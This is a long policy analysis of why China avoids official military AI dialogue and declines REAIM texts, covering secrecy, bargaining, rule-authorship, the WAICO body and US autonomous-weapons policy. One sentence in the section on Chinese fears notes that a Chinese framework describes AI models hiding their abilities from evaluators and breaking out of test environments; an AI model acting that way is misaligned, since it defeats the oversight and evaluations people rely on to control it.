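China's government has often used meetings between the Chinese and American armed forces as a bargaining tool, offering them when relations are good and withdrawing them when it is angry. Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post in 2023 that direct communication remained largely frozen for a year after China suspended it in August 2022 over Taiwan, and that Xi rejected an American offer to restore it. Charles Q. Brown Jr., chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the PLA's Joint Staff Department, spoke by video on 21 December 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*. Defence officials met at the Pentagon the next month.

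The improvement was partial. In November 2024 China's defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet his American counterpart. Robertson (2024), in Defense News, called closing such channels a longtime Chinese tactic for expressing frustration, and noted that American officials admitted the talks achieved little. The PLA thus withheld an ordinary meeting within days of Xi agreeing with Biden on a nuclear principle in Lima. The Department of Defense concluded that China uses military contacts "to punish or reward" the United States and does not value them as a source of stability.

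Talks on AI would be another useful reward for Beijing to offer or withhold. It knew from the Pentagon's two requests that Washington wanted them, which gave it a reason to hold back. On this reading, China might eventually agree to talks in exchange for concessions on chips or Taiwan, though there is no public evidence that it has ever said what it would want in return.

Bargaining explains interruptions in military talks better than it explains a refusal to discuss military AI that continues when relations are good. Even in 2024 the PLA took part in a new working group on translating defence terms and another on crisis communication. In December 2025 Alvaro Smith, the official responsible for China at the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), met Major General Ye Jiang in Washington for annual policy talks and repeated his support for wider contacts, according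 to the department's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). By July 2026 Smith was describing military communication as "stronger than it has been in years", Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. If Beijing were saving AI talks as a reward, this would have been a good time to offer them, yet neither government has announced a military dialogue on AI. Either Washington has not offered enough in return or the PLA does not want such a dialogue, and secrecy explains the second possibility better than bargaining does.

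Some of the delay may be bureaucratic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the planned dialogue on AI safety, argues that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security and access to top leaders. That would slow dialogue even between governments that trusted each other. It is a better explanation for the narrow trade-led talks than for the PLA's refusals, because the PLA already has an office for foreign military contacts that has handled other sensitive subjects.

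### Uncertainty as a deterrent

Concealment may have military value even when there is little to conceal. An American planner who does not know whether Chinese AI can coordinate hundreds of drones has to prepare for the possibility that it can. Such doubt is useful to a country that believes its forces are weaker, and the Pentagon reports that the PLA considers itself weaker than the US military. According to the same report, PLA leaders want "assassin's mace" capabilities, meaning weapons that bring surprise and decisive victory, and China has not disclosed significant requirements of its military goals for 2027.

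The PLA reveals some of its weapons because they can deter only adversaries who know about them. On 3 September 2025 it paraded new equipment through Beijing, and PLA Daily drew attention to the "unmanned intelligent" units. Foreigners could count the vehicles but could not see how well the software worked. Nouwens concludes that outsiders lack the systematic, reliable information needed to measure how far AI has spread through the Chinese forces.

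Uncertainty can also provoke the rival it is meant to restrain. Thompson (2025) writes in *After the Parade* that the United States responded to the display by strengthening deterrence against China, and that the resulting competition is more dangerous because the two militaries lack sustained contact. Nouwens warns that AI-assisted command would raise the risk of escalation if outsiders did not understand how the PLA reached its decisions. The false alarm Allen describes would be more dangerous for the same reason.

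The PLA may consider these dangers manageable. Its theorists write about "war control", the idea that a country can set the timing, pace and scale of a conflict, and the Pentagon sees growing comfort with escalation in recent Chinese texts. Officers who believed they could control a crisis would see less need to discuss accidents with the Americans beforehand. This part of the explanation is almost entirely inference. The Pentagon is a potential opponent of the PLA, and neither it nor Nouwens cites a Chinese text that recommends staying silent about AI to deter the United States.

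### Unofficial talks and texts that disclose nothing

Chinese experts do discuss military AI with Americans, in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua and elsewhere. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua listed target identification, compliance with international law, training data and system safety among the topics.

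These talks are compatible with official secrecy because participants do not have to describe current Chinese systems. A scholar need not know what the PLA has built to discuss which targets a machine should never attack, and Beijing can learn how Americans think about the question without making any commitments. Keeping the talks confidential while they are under way also helps. When DefenseScoop (2024) reported on unofficial US-China talks in Thailand, American participants asked it to hold the story until the meeting ended.

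The unofficial talks may still have influenced official policy. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American delegation, said at the Brookings event that the group had agreed on human control of nuclear launch decisions before the two presidents endorsed the principle in Lima. If the talks did influence that endorsement, Chinese leaders were willing to adopt an idea from the dialogue when it required no disclosure. Xiao also said that declining trust and fierce technological competition had made confidence-building measures harder to establish, which points to a cause other than secrecy.

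China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint for Action in Seoul is harder to explain by secrecy, because a government could endorse that text without describing a single weapon. Defenders of the explanation can reply that a government that has praised legal reviews and exchanges of good practice may later face the embarrassment of explaining why it will not share its own. This reply is stronger for the 2026 text, which suggested joint exercises and visits to facilities, although governments could decline these on national security grounds.

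But China had endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague, which already invited governments to exchange good practice. Britain, France and Pakistan, all nuclear powers with military secrets, endorsed both later texts. Secrecy therefore explains the Seoul refusal only if the PLA had reason to fear follow-up questions more in 2024 than in 2023, and more than those three armies did. Secrecy explains China's response to the Pentagon's requests much more easily, because accepting them would have put Chinese officers in a room with Americans whose job was to ask such questions.

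## The explanation from who writes the rules, and China's own account

If secrecy does not fully explain China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint for Action, the reason may be who wrote it. On this view, Beijing could accept rules on military AI but objects to rules that the United States and its allies draft outside the United Nations. Chinese officials have said much that fits this view, though none appears to have publicly given it as the reason for refusing a REAIM text.

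### What Chinese officials have said

Li Chijiang, a deputy director general of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation at A Coruña in February 2026. According to the ministry's readout, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he urged all countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", keep weapon systems under human control and support the UN "in playing its due role". He said China would stay out of any AI arms race and maintain "policy transparency", and would continue bringing AI into its armed forces as its security required.

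It would be hard to show that a government had broken the promise about an arms race, because it can describe any purchase as a response to its own security needs. The promise of transparency is also weaker than it sounds. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, discusses openness about nuclear weapons and calls transparency in "intentions and policies" the most practical kind. It adds that each state should decide voluntarily what to disclose. If Li meant the same for AI, China would publish its principles but not its test results or the number of its systems, which is roughly what it does now.

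Chinese officials have been most consistent in saying that governments should negotiate at the UN. In April 2025 China answered a General Assembly request for views on military AI with five principles, the last of which was multilateralism. It wanted governance frameworks with "broad participation and extensive consensus", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). In the white paper, the government says it participates fully in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons and rejects attempts to replace the UN as a platform. Shen Jian, the disarmament ambassador, repeated the call for universal participation at the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

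None of them said that the UN should be the only forum. China's 2025 submission welcomed "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties", and China has sent delegations to all three REAIM summits. It could fairly say, though, that the summits have not been open to all. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada noted that South Korea and its co-hosts left Russia out of the Seoul meeting because of its invasion of Ukraine.

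The complaint that some states preach responsibility while seeking dominance comes partly from officials and partly from the state press. Asked in March 2026 about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI, the Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said China opposed using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. In the white paper, the government accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking absolute strategic superiority. It also objects to "discriminatory and exclusive rules" that blocs of countries write for new technologies, and says these cannot replace universal norms or excuse sanctions. That passage covers space and cyberspace as well as AI, and it does not name REAIM.

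Li does not explain in the translated readout why China did not endorse the Pathways to Action. The fullest explanation comes from an article by Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang, which Geopolitechs also summarises. Jin wrote that Washington prefers "small-circle" rules within its alliances and presents itself as a "responsible user of AI" to shift pressure onto its rivals. According to Jin, China had doubts about vague phrases such as "responsible use", saw nothing in the text to offset the head start of the leading military powers, and feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance of the technology.

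Jin's article is the nearest thing to a public Chinese explanation, but parts of it are hard to reconcile. China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, which was vaguer than the Pathways, so vagueness alone cannot have been the obstacle. Nor did the Pathways simply come from an American circle, since the United States refused it too. Jin attributes that refusal to Washington's fear of losing its lead, but then the same text would both threaten and support American dominance. He could answer that a rule may annoy the leading country and still hurt the one behind it more. He also concedes that China is catching up and needs "strategic space" for its own research and deployment, which is a reason to dislike the rules whoever wrote them.

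### What drafting power is worth

Foreign analysts tend to state the argument about authorship more bluntly. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, told Fox News (2024) after the Seoul summit that China is "always wary" of agreements it did not help to create, and that Beijing sees them as attempts to limit its military edge. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also gives both motives. It says China prefers UN-led frameworks to those Beijing thinks the West dominates, and that observers suspect China wants to compete freely with the United States. The foundation also reports that the Chinese delegation at the ministers' session in Seoul stressed that China had already launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative, and this supports the argument about authorship.

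The view that China generally opposes signing multilateral agreements, which Fox News also attributes to Herman, goes too far. By its government's count, China has signed or ratified more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties, and it joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020. It does tend to propose its own draft when a new field opens up. With Russia, it submitted a draft treaty on weapons in space to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 2008 and a code of conduct on information security to the UN General Assembly in 2011.

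Governments care who drafts a text like the Blueprint, even though nobody can enforce it, partly because whoever writes the first draft chooses the terms and everyone else has to ask for changes. China knows this from nuclear diplomacy, where it led the work on two editions of a shared glossary for the five recognised nuclear powers. The definition of "responsible", for example, affects how the American armed forces and the PLA compare. If it means that an army has published a testing policy, the American forces look responsible and the PLA does not, but the judgement may well be reversed if it means that a state does not seek superiority over others.

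Whoever writes the rules also decides which systems they cover. One army might use AI mainly in software that suggests targets to staff officers, while another buys thousands of cheap drones that find their own targets. A text on autonomous weapons would put nearly all of the burden on the second army, and a text on software for commanders would put it on the first. A diplomat could present either as a sensible statement on military AI. The Blueprint covers both kinds of system and several others, whereas the definition China proposed in Geneva covers a small class of weapons and no advisory software.

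Breaking a voluntary commitment damages only a government's reputation, so it also matters which governments a text would embarrass. If armies were called on to share their methods of legal review, an army that had already published its methods would comply immediately, while one that had not would face questions from journalists and rival diplomats every year. Because the PLA publishes less than the Pentagon, those questions would mostly go to Beijing. A text condemning the pursuit of absolute advantage would instead draw questions to Washington, and Chinese diplomats have been proposing that commitment since 2021.

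Some Chinese scholars saw the REAIM process this way from the start. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) commented on the summit in The Hague in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a paper for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). They wrote that while governments were still arguing over whether to ban autonomous weapons or agree on good practice, the United States and Europe were using "soft rules" to build their own advantage. The white paper's remark about sanctions adds the fear that refusing to follow a bloc's code could become a pretext for cutting a country off from technology. The government gives no example from AI, but the fear is not far-fetched, since China has lived with American chip controls for years.

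### China as an author on civilian AI

China has done much of the rule-writing on civilian AI itself. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department keeps a public list of China's positions on AI, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, with seven documents dated from November 2022 to September 2025. They include the Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration from Shanghai, plans for capacity-building and for governance, and a scheme for international cooperation. Only one, the April 2025 submission, is specifically about military AI.

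If Beijing cares about who writes the rules, that would explain both its openness on civilian AI and its reserve on military AI, and neither would tell us much about how it ranks the dangers. In the civilian field, China can attract support for its own texts because it offers things many governments want, such as open models and training for poorer countries. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who warned against American-defined frameworks before the talks with Washington, also argued, according to AI Safety in China, that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers and that "AI security" should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange.

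#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The most ambitious of China's projects is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi called the organization a response to the needs of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres described it as a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

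Five more governments, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam, signed on 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, and the Standing Committee of China's legislature had decided to ratify the agreement. At a briefing that day, the ministry's spokesman said China was "taking the lead" on ratification and would work to get the organisation running (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. No other country appears to have announced one by 5 December, so WAICO had a host city and members but probably did not legally exist yet.

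Under the WAICO agreement, members are to align their "governance rules and technical standards", among other tasks, which is close to a pure power to write rules. According to the legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a Council of all members will decide by consensus where it can. Otherwise, two-thirds of the members present and voting are enough, provided that two-thirds of the membership attends. If all 38 founders ratify, 26 of them could hold a meeting and 18 could carry a proposal. If only three ratify, two could decide for everyone, and Magliveras worries that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement. Members will pay according to the scale of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. Companies and individuals may also contribute if the Council approves.

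Magliveras thinks WAICO's promoters are mainly courting Asia and Africa, and possibly Latin America, and he expects that some Western governments will never join. He also thinks WAICO's output could end up in the UN's work on AI, where no treaty is under discussion. Members do not seem to see joining as choosing a camp. Kenya, which co-hosted the Seoul summit on military AI, signed the agreement, and so did Pakistan, which endorsed both the Blueprint and the Pathways.

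China complains about rules made outside the UN, but it has now founded a body to make them. WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China can reasonably answer that any state may join, that the agreement provides for convergence with the UN process, and that Guterres came to the opening. But the Dutch and Spanish could say similar things about REAIM, since the UN took up military AI after their summits had begun and any government on the guest list could endorse the texts.

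The agreement also restricts WAICO to civilian AI. If China's main complaint about military AI were its lack of drafting power, WAICO, which it designed and hosts, would have been the obvious place to fix that. The exclusion has innocent explanations. The UN's own civilian resolutions draw the same line, and discussing weapons in an organisation with Russia and Iran as members would have deterred many other countries from joining. China can also say, as it always has, that military AI belongs in the UN. Even so, China was free to write the first draft and chose to leave military AI out.

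### Texts that China accepted from other authors

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain drafted, and endorsed the Call to Action at a summit the Dutch hosted. Either case alone refutes a crude version of the argument, that Beijing rejects any text it did not write.

China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration is easier to explain than its absence from the Seoul ministers' statement. The Declaration defined very little, so China gave up little drafting power by signing and could present its signature as a step in the same direction as its own Initiative. The shared thresholds in the Seoul statement depend on definitions in a way that a general declaration does not. The Chinese government has not explained its absence, so this reading rests on the sequence of events.

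China's endorsement of the Call to Action is harder to explain, because the Call concerned armed forces. One reply is that China had fewer proposals of its own to defend in February 2023, before the Global AI Governance Initiative and China's UN resolution on capacity-building. At her press briefing after the Seoul summit, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred reporters to the Initiative for a systematic view of China's proposals. But China already had its 2021 position paper on military AI, and it still endorsed the Call.

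Chinese officials have shown little attachment to the Call since. In November 2023, when a journalist asked for China's position on military AI, Defence Ministry spokesman Wu Qian credited the Initiative with giving China a leading voice, mentioned China's papers to the UN, and offered to seek consensus with other countries on norms for military use. His reply, published on the PLA's website, did not mention the Call. The white paper's section on military AI lists the Initiative, the 2021 paper and the UN expert group, but also omits the Call.

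Unlike the Call, the Blueprint referred favorably to the American declaration on military AI, so China would have had to put its name to that reference to endorse the document. This would matter to a government sensitive about who writes the rules. Diplomats notice such references, although no Chinese official appears to have raised this one and the Blueprint also mentioned the UN expert group.

The argument therefore works best as a modest claim that China will accept a foreign draft while it stays general, but cares who wrote it once its definitions are specific enough to put a country at a disadvantage. That fits China's acceptance of the Bletchley and Hague texts and its two refusals in Seoul. A desire for secrecy would also explain this pattern, though, because a more specific text would lead to more awkward questions.

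### The charge that China's definition is empty

Critics take a harsher view of how China would write the rules. The ban it has proposed in the UN expert group would cover only weapons that have all five traits it lists, and few generals would want an unstoppable weapon that kills indiscriminately. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little even for the weapons it did cover. If China writes rules this way, it may want to help draft them to make sure they do not bind the PLA.

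Chinese diplomats have two main replies. The first is a forecast that weapons without human oversight will soon exist. The protocol on blinding lasers was also narrow, and states agreed on it before those lasers had spread. The second reply is that everything outside the ban must remain under human control "at all times", as Shen Jian told the UN in June 2026. A country that followed this rule would have to give up a lot, including any drone its operators could not recall.

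The weakness is that Wu in 2023, the submission and the white paper in 2025, and Shen in 2026 all referred to human control over "relevant" weapon systems without specifying which systems are relevant. Jiang Bin used the same word in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The gap may be an opening position, since China has offered to discuss its "people-centered approach" further with other governments, but after at least three years of the same wording, it looks more like a deliberate omission.

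In WAICO, which deals only with civilian AI, China agreed to a rule that lets other members outvote it. For weapons, it prefers the UN expert group, where any member can block a text. It abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, although most of the Assembly's members are neither Western nor allied to the United States. China's caution on weapons is therefore hard to explain by who wrote the rules. It is easier to understand as a wish to keep a veto over any rules that would apply to its military.

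## The view that the contrast is overstated

The explanations based on secrecy and authorship both depend on China behaving differently on civilian and military AI. Some critics doubt that it does because they consider its civilian openness shallow. Other observers regard its military caution as normal for a country with a large army. The two objections are independent and require different evidence.

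### The case that China's civilian openness is shallow

China's international commitments on civilian AI have constrained it very little. The summit texts it signed are non-binding, it did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks, and the Chinese companies that promised safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments missed the deadline. A government that wanted a reputation for responsibility without restricting its own developers could have made much the same choices.

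That reputation is useful to China, especially among developing countries. More than 140 countries co-sponsored its 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, and the World AI Cooperation Organization has 38 founding members. Each country has one vote in the Assembly, so the goodwill China gains by offering training and free models may help it win votes on subjects unrelated to AI.

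Safety diplomacy also gives China a platform for its case against American chip controls. On 17 October 2023 the United States tightened its limits on sales of advanced chips to China. The next day Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes exclusive groups and unilateral measures that hold back other countries' AI or disrupt its supply chain. Officials had probably drafted the Initiative before the American announcement, but the first controls were already a year old. In a forum on sharing AI safely, China can present the controls as a harm to every country that wants the technology, rather than only as its own trade grievance.

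Cooperation might also bring China technical benefits. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, warns that many safety techniques also make AI more capable. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could be used to train a model to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be particularly valuable to Chinese developers short of chips. China would therefore have a reason to seek safety research from abroad even if it did not fear AI.

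#### What the companies agreed to test

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, focused on what China means by safety, in response to Western analysts who saw Chinese and international views converging. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had found "a surprising consensus" on safeguards in the pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had written that China cares about the same risks as Americans do.

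Colville looked at the signatories' other work. According to the China Media Project, ten of the 17 contributed to the Cyberspace Administration's testing standards, as did two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and his Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan. A set of sample test questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standards, shows how much can count as a violation of "core socialist values". It treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism.

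He then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's efforts to protect the traditions of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but added government-sponsored ones. On another question, Zhipu's model denied that Taiwan had gone through any process of democratisation. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments.

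A few prompts are not enough to tell how often the models behave this way. But Colville used DeepSeek's model through an outside provider rather than the company's website, so the evasion probably comes from training and would remain wherever people install the model. He also argues that this kind of safety can itself be dangerous, because some specialists consider AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion a catastrophic risk.

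Domestic censorship also weakens China's promises. Wang writes that the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua University law professor who had warned about surveillance, and suspended her account. China has no independent pressure groups, so nobody outside the state can embarrass the government for neglecting a voluntary safety commitment, and it will keep the commitment only as long as it sees a reason to.

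### The evidence that the fears are real

Chinese officials were warning about loss of control before the government had signed anything or launched a programme. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must always be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's memo on encouraging signs from China includes the speech. In the same passage Zhang called on governments to prevent "autonomous machine killing", so he did not separate civilian dangers from military ones.

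Documents written for a Chinese audience are better evidence than speeches to foreigners, which are easy to make. The memo cites The Economist's account of the Communist Party's "third plenum", a meeting of its Central Committee in July 2024. The official report listed AI risks beside biohazards and natural disasters, and called for the first time for monitoring of AI safety. Officials across China treat such reports as instructions. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also covers political security, so there is some doubt about what they were told to monitor, but the listing beside biohazards and natural disasters suggests physical danger.

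The Governance Framework also addresses Chinese developers more than foreign diplomats. Its 2026 version describes models that hide their abilities from evaluators and break out of test environments. These risks are unrelated to censorship, which indicates that the committee had other concerns as well.

Some of the scientists' statements are better evidence of sincere concern than others. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short or the long term, and he signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. The pause would have affected American laboratories first, since they were ahead, so China had little to lose from his signature. His remark in a 2024 interview that a superintelligence would see people "as humans see ants" had no diplomatic value for China, and it reads more like a conviction.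 RAND also reports that senior staff at some Chinese institutions have expressed concern about dangers to the whole planet and support for international cooperation on them.

Binding rules are a better test of China's approach to civilian AI safety than statements are. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still debating the idea. The regulations therefore do more than ban certain topics, though illegal content is among the things companies must report.

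A party that censors what chatbots say about Taiwan also has good reason to fear a model that nobody can control. Colville does not deny this. He accepts that scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks, and that some of the 31 risks in the standards match international ones. He disagrees with Singer and Sheehan mainly about priorities, and the rules support him on this. A company cannot legally launch a model in China until the model has passed the political tests, while most of what Chinese bodies have written about catastrophic risk is still guidance.

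The argument that China's engagement is shallow is therefore strong about enforcement and China's signatures on international documents, but weak about whether Chinese officials are worried. Much of the contrast would remain even if all the civilian texts were insincere, because China has published three versions of a detailed framework on the dangers of civilian AI and its armed forces have released nothing like it.

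### Civilian rules that leave armies out

Defenders of China can reply that other governments also exempt military uses from their AI rules. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most extensive AI law anywhere. Article 2 exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The preamble gives two reasons: national security remains the responsibility of the member states under the EU treaties, and international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force.

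For example, a French company might build software that finds vehicles in drone footage. If it sells the software only to the army, the Act does not apply. If the army later lends it to the traffic police, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. If the company sells one version to both customers from the start, the Act covers the product but not the army's use of it. The General Assembly adopted the same division by user, but the Act sets it out in enough detail for a court to apply.

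The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a legally binding treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed it that day. Article 3 excludes national defence from the treaty, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence from all its work.

It makes no sense to fault TC260 for leaving the People's Liberation Army (PLA) out of the Governance Framework when the EU and the Council of Europe also left European armies out of their rules. But these exclusions show only how governments divide work between institutions, and are weak evidence of what a government will accept on military AI. France, for example, accepted the AI Act's military exclusion in the same year that it endorsed the Blueprint for Action on military AI. China's record has to be judged by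 its response to the military texts themselves.

### The military powers outside the REAIM texts

China is one of many countries that have withheld endorsement from international texts on military AI. The table compares how the major military powers responded to one civilian text and two military ones.

| Country | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
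|---|---|---|---|
| China | Signed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| India | Signed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Israel | Signed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| United States | Signed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Britain and France | Signed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Pakistan | Not at the summit | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Russia | Not at the summit | Not invited | Absent |

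India and Israel have the same record as China. India hosted the civilian AI summit in February 2026, within weeks of staying off the REAIM list. Israel went to The Hague in 2023 but, unlike China, did not endorse the Call to Action. Some American allies, including Poland and the three Baltic states, are also missing from the list of Pathways endorsers that the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes, though these four would be among the first to face a Russian attack.

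Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the difficulty in A Coruña as a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Each government might prefer every army to accept limits, but none wants to accept them alone. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were also uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If so, China's habit of accepting general texts and avoiding specific ones is common.

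The major powers also take similar positions in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. In 2025 most states wanted to delete the word "lethal" from the group's description of these weapons, so that it would cover machines that injure people or destroy property. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, according to Bruun and colleagues. India and Israel had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most of the group supported. The United States accepted control and judgment as useful guidance but denied that existing law requires them. On these points China was one of several large arms producers trying to keep any future rules narrow.

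Nuclear weapons show a similar pattern. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published by the American law and security website Just Security, reports that China objected to the Blueprint mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions. The article names no source for this explanation, and China has never confirmed it. If it is right, China objected to the kind of commitment that other nuclear powers also resist. An expert commission set up by the Dutch government had recommended a binding agreement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the summit in A Coruña left it out. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), this is unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

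Britain and France are hard to reconcile with the argument that major powers are naturally guarded. Both have nuclear weapons and advanced arms industries, and both have endorsed every REAIM text. Until 2025, the United States had also endorsed every one.

### How the United States went from sponsor to non-signer

Under President Biden, the United States endorsed the first two REAIM texts and promoted its own declaration on military AI. Work on that declaration stopped after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Just Security.

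The new administration gave its reasons that October, when it voted against the UN's second resolution on military AI. It argued that the resolution could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American forces. It also said that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

Official US strategy moved in the same direction. The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and proposes to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". It limits AI to "any lawful use", so the details depend on American law and the lawyers who interpret it. The administration's National Defense Strategy dismisses the rules-based international order as a "cloud-castle" abstraction.

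The Americans therefore arrived in A Coruña four weeks later with little interest in another text. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary by Horowitz and Kahn, reports that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller than in Seoul. Washington appears to have given no separate reason for declining to endorse the Pathways, but its position was already clear. In April it went further and refused to let the UN Disarmament Commission discuss emerging technology, accusing the UN of seeking "centralized governance". *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the United States had apparently not objected to the subject the year before.

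Quarrels between the United States and Europe also contributed to the low turnout. Delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about transatlantic relations had made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements. This explains smaller allies' hesitation better than it explains Washington's own decision.

The American reversal helps China's defenders, since nobody can now present the refusal in A Coruña as peculiarly Chinese. But it also weakens the claim that major powers are bound to be guarded, because the United States had the same armed forces and the same rivals when it accepted the Blueprint in September 2024, under a different president. The two governments also give nearly opposite reasons for their positions. The United States objects to the UN taking charge of military AI, whereas China says the UN should lead and voted for the resolution that the United States opposed.

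### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and is marked as cleared for public release. The Department of Defense announced the update the same day in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*.

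Under the Directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own once switched on. The Directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. Certain defensive systems under human supervision, such as the guns that protect ships from missiles, are exempt from the review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the military need is urgent.

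Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that the 2023 revision of the Directive expanded the text from 15 pages to 24. The revision added a full-page flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to oversee the process. Experts told the publication that the changes added no major new limits. The Directive is useful to outsiders more for its clarity than its strictness, because anyone can read who has to approve an autonomous weapon and on what grounds.

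The Trump administration has since put the rules in doubt. On 5 June 2026 the president signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI across the national security agencies and for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. Chinese diplomats, who have condemned the pursuit of absolute military advantage since 2021, can fairly object to that phrase. The memorandum also accuses America's competitors, without naming any country, of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

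The memorandum keeps some safeguards. AI systems must be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them, and commanders stay accountable. But the memorandum also cancels Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and the guidance that followed from it. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A new classified annex may contain a similar ban, but the public cannot check.

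The update to the Directive was due by 3 September, but no new public version appears to have been published by 5 December. The Pentagon is also building an organisation to use the weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. They intend to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January.

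### What China does not publish

American openness about military AI is imperfect and may be shrinking, but is still far greater than China's. China has published principles for all states, a proposed definition of the weapons it would ban, and a white paper. No Chinese counterpart to the Directive appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which officer in China approves an autonomous weapon, whether a review takes place before development, or when commanders may skip that review.

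| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of autonomous weapons | Public directive with a flowchart | No public rules |
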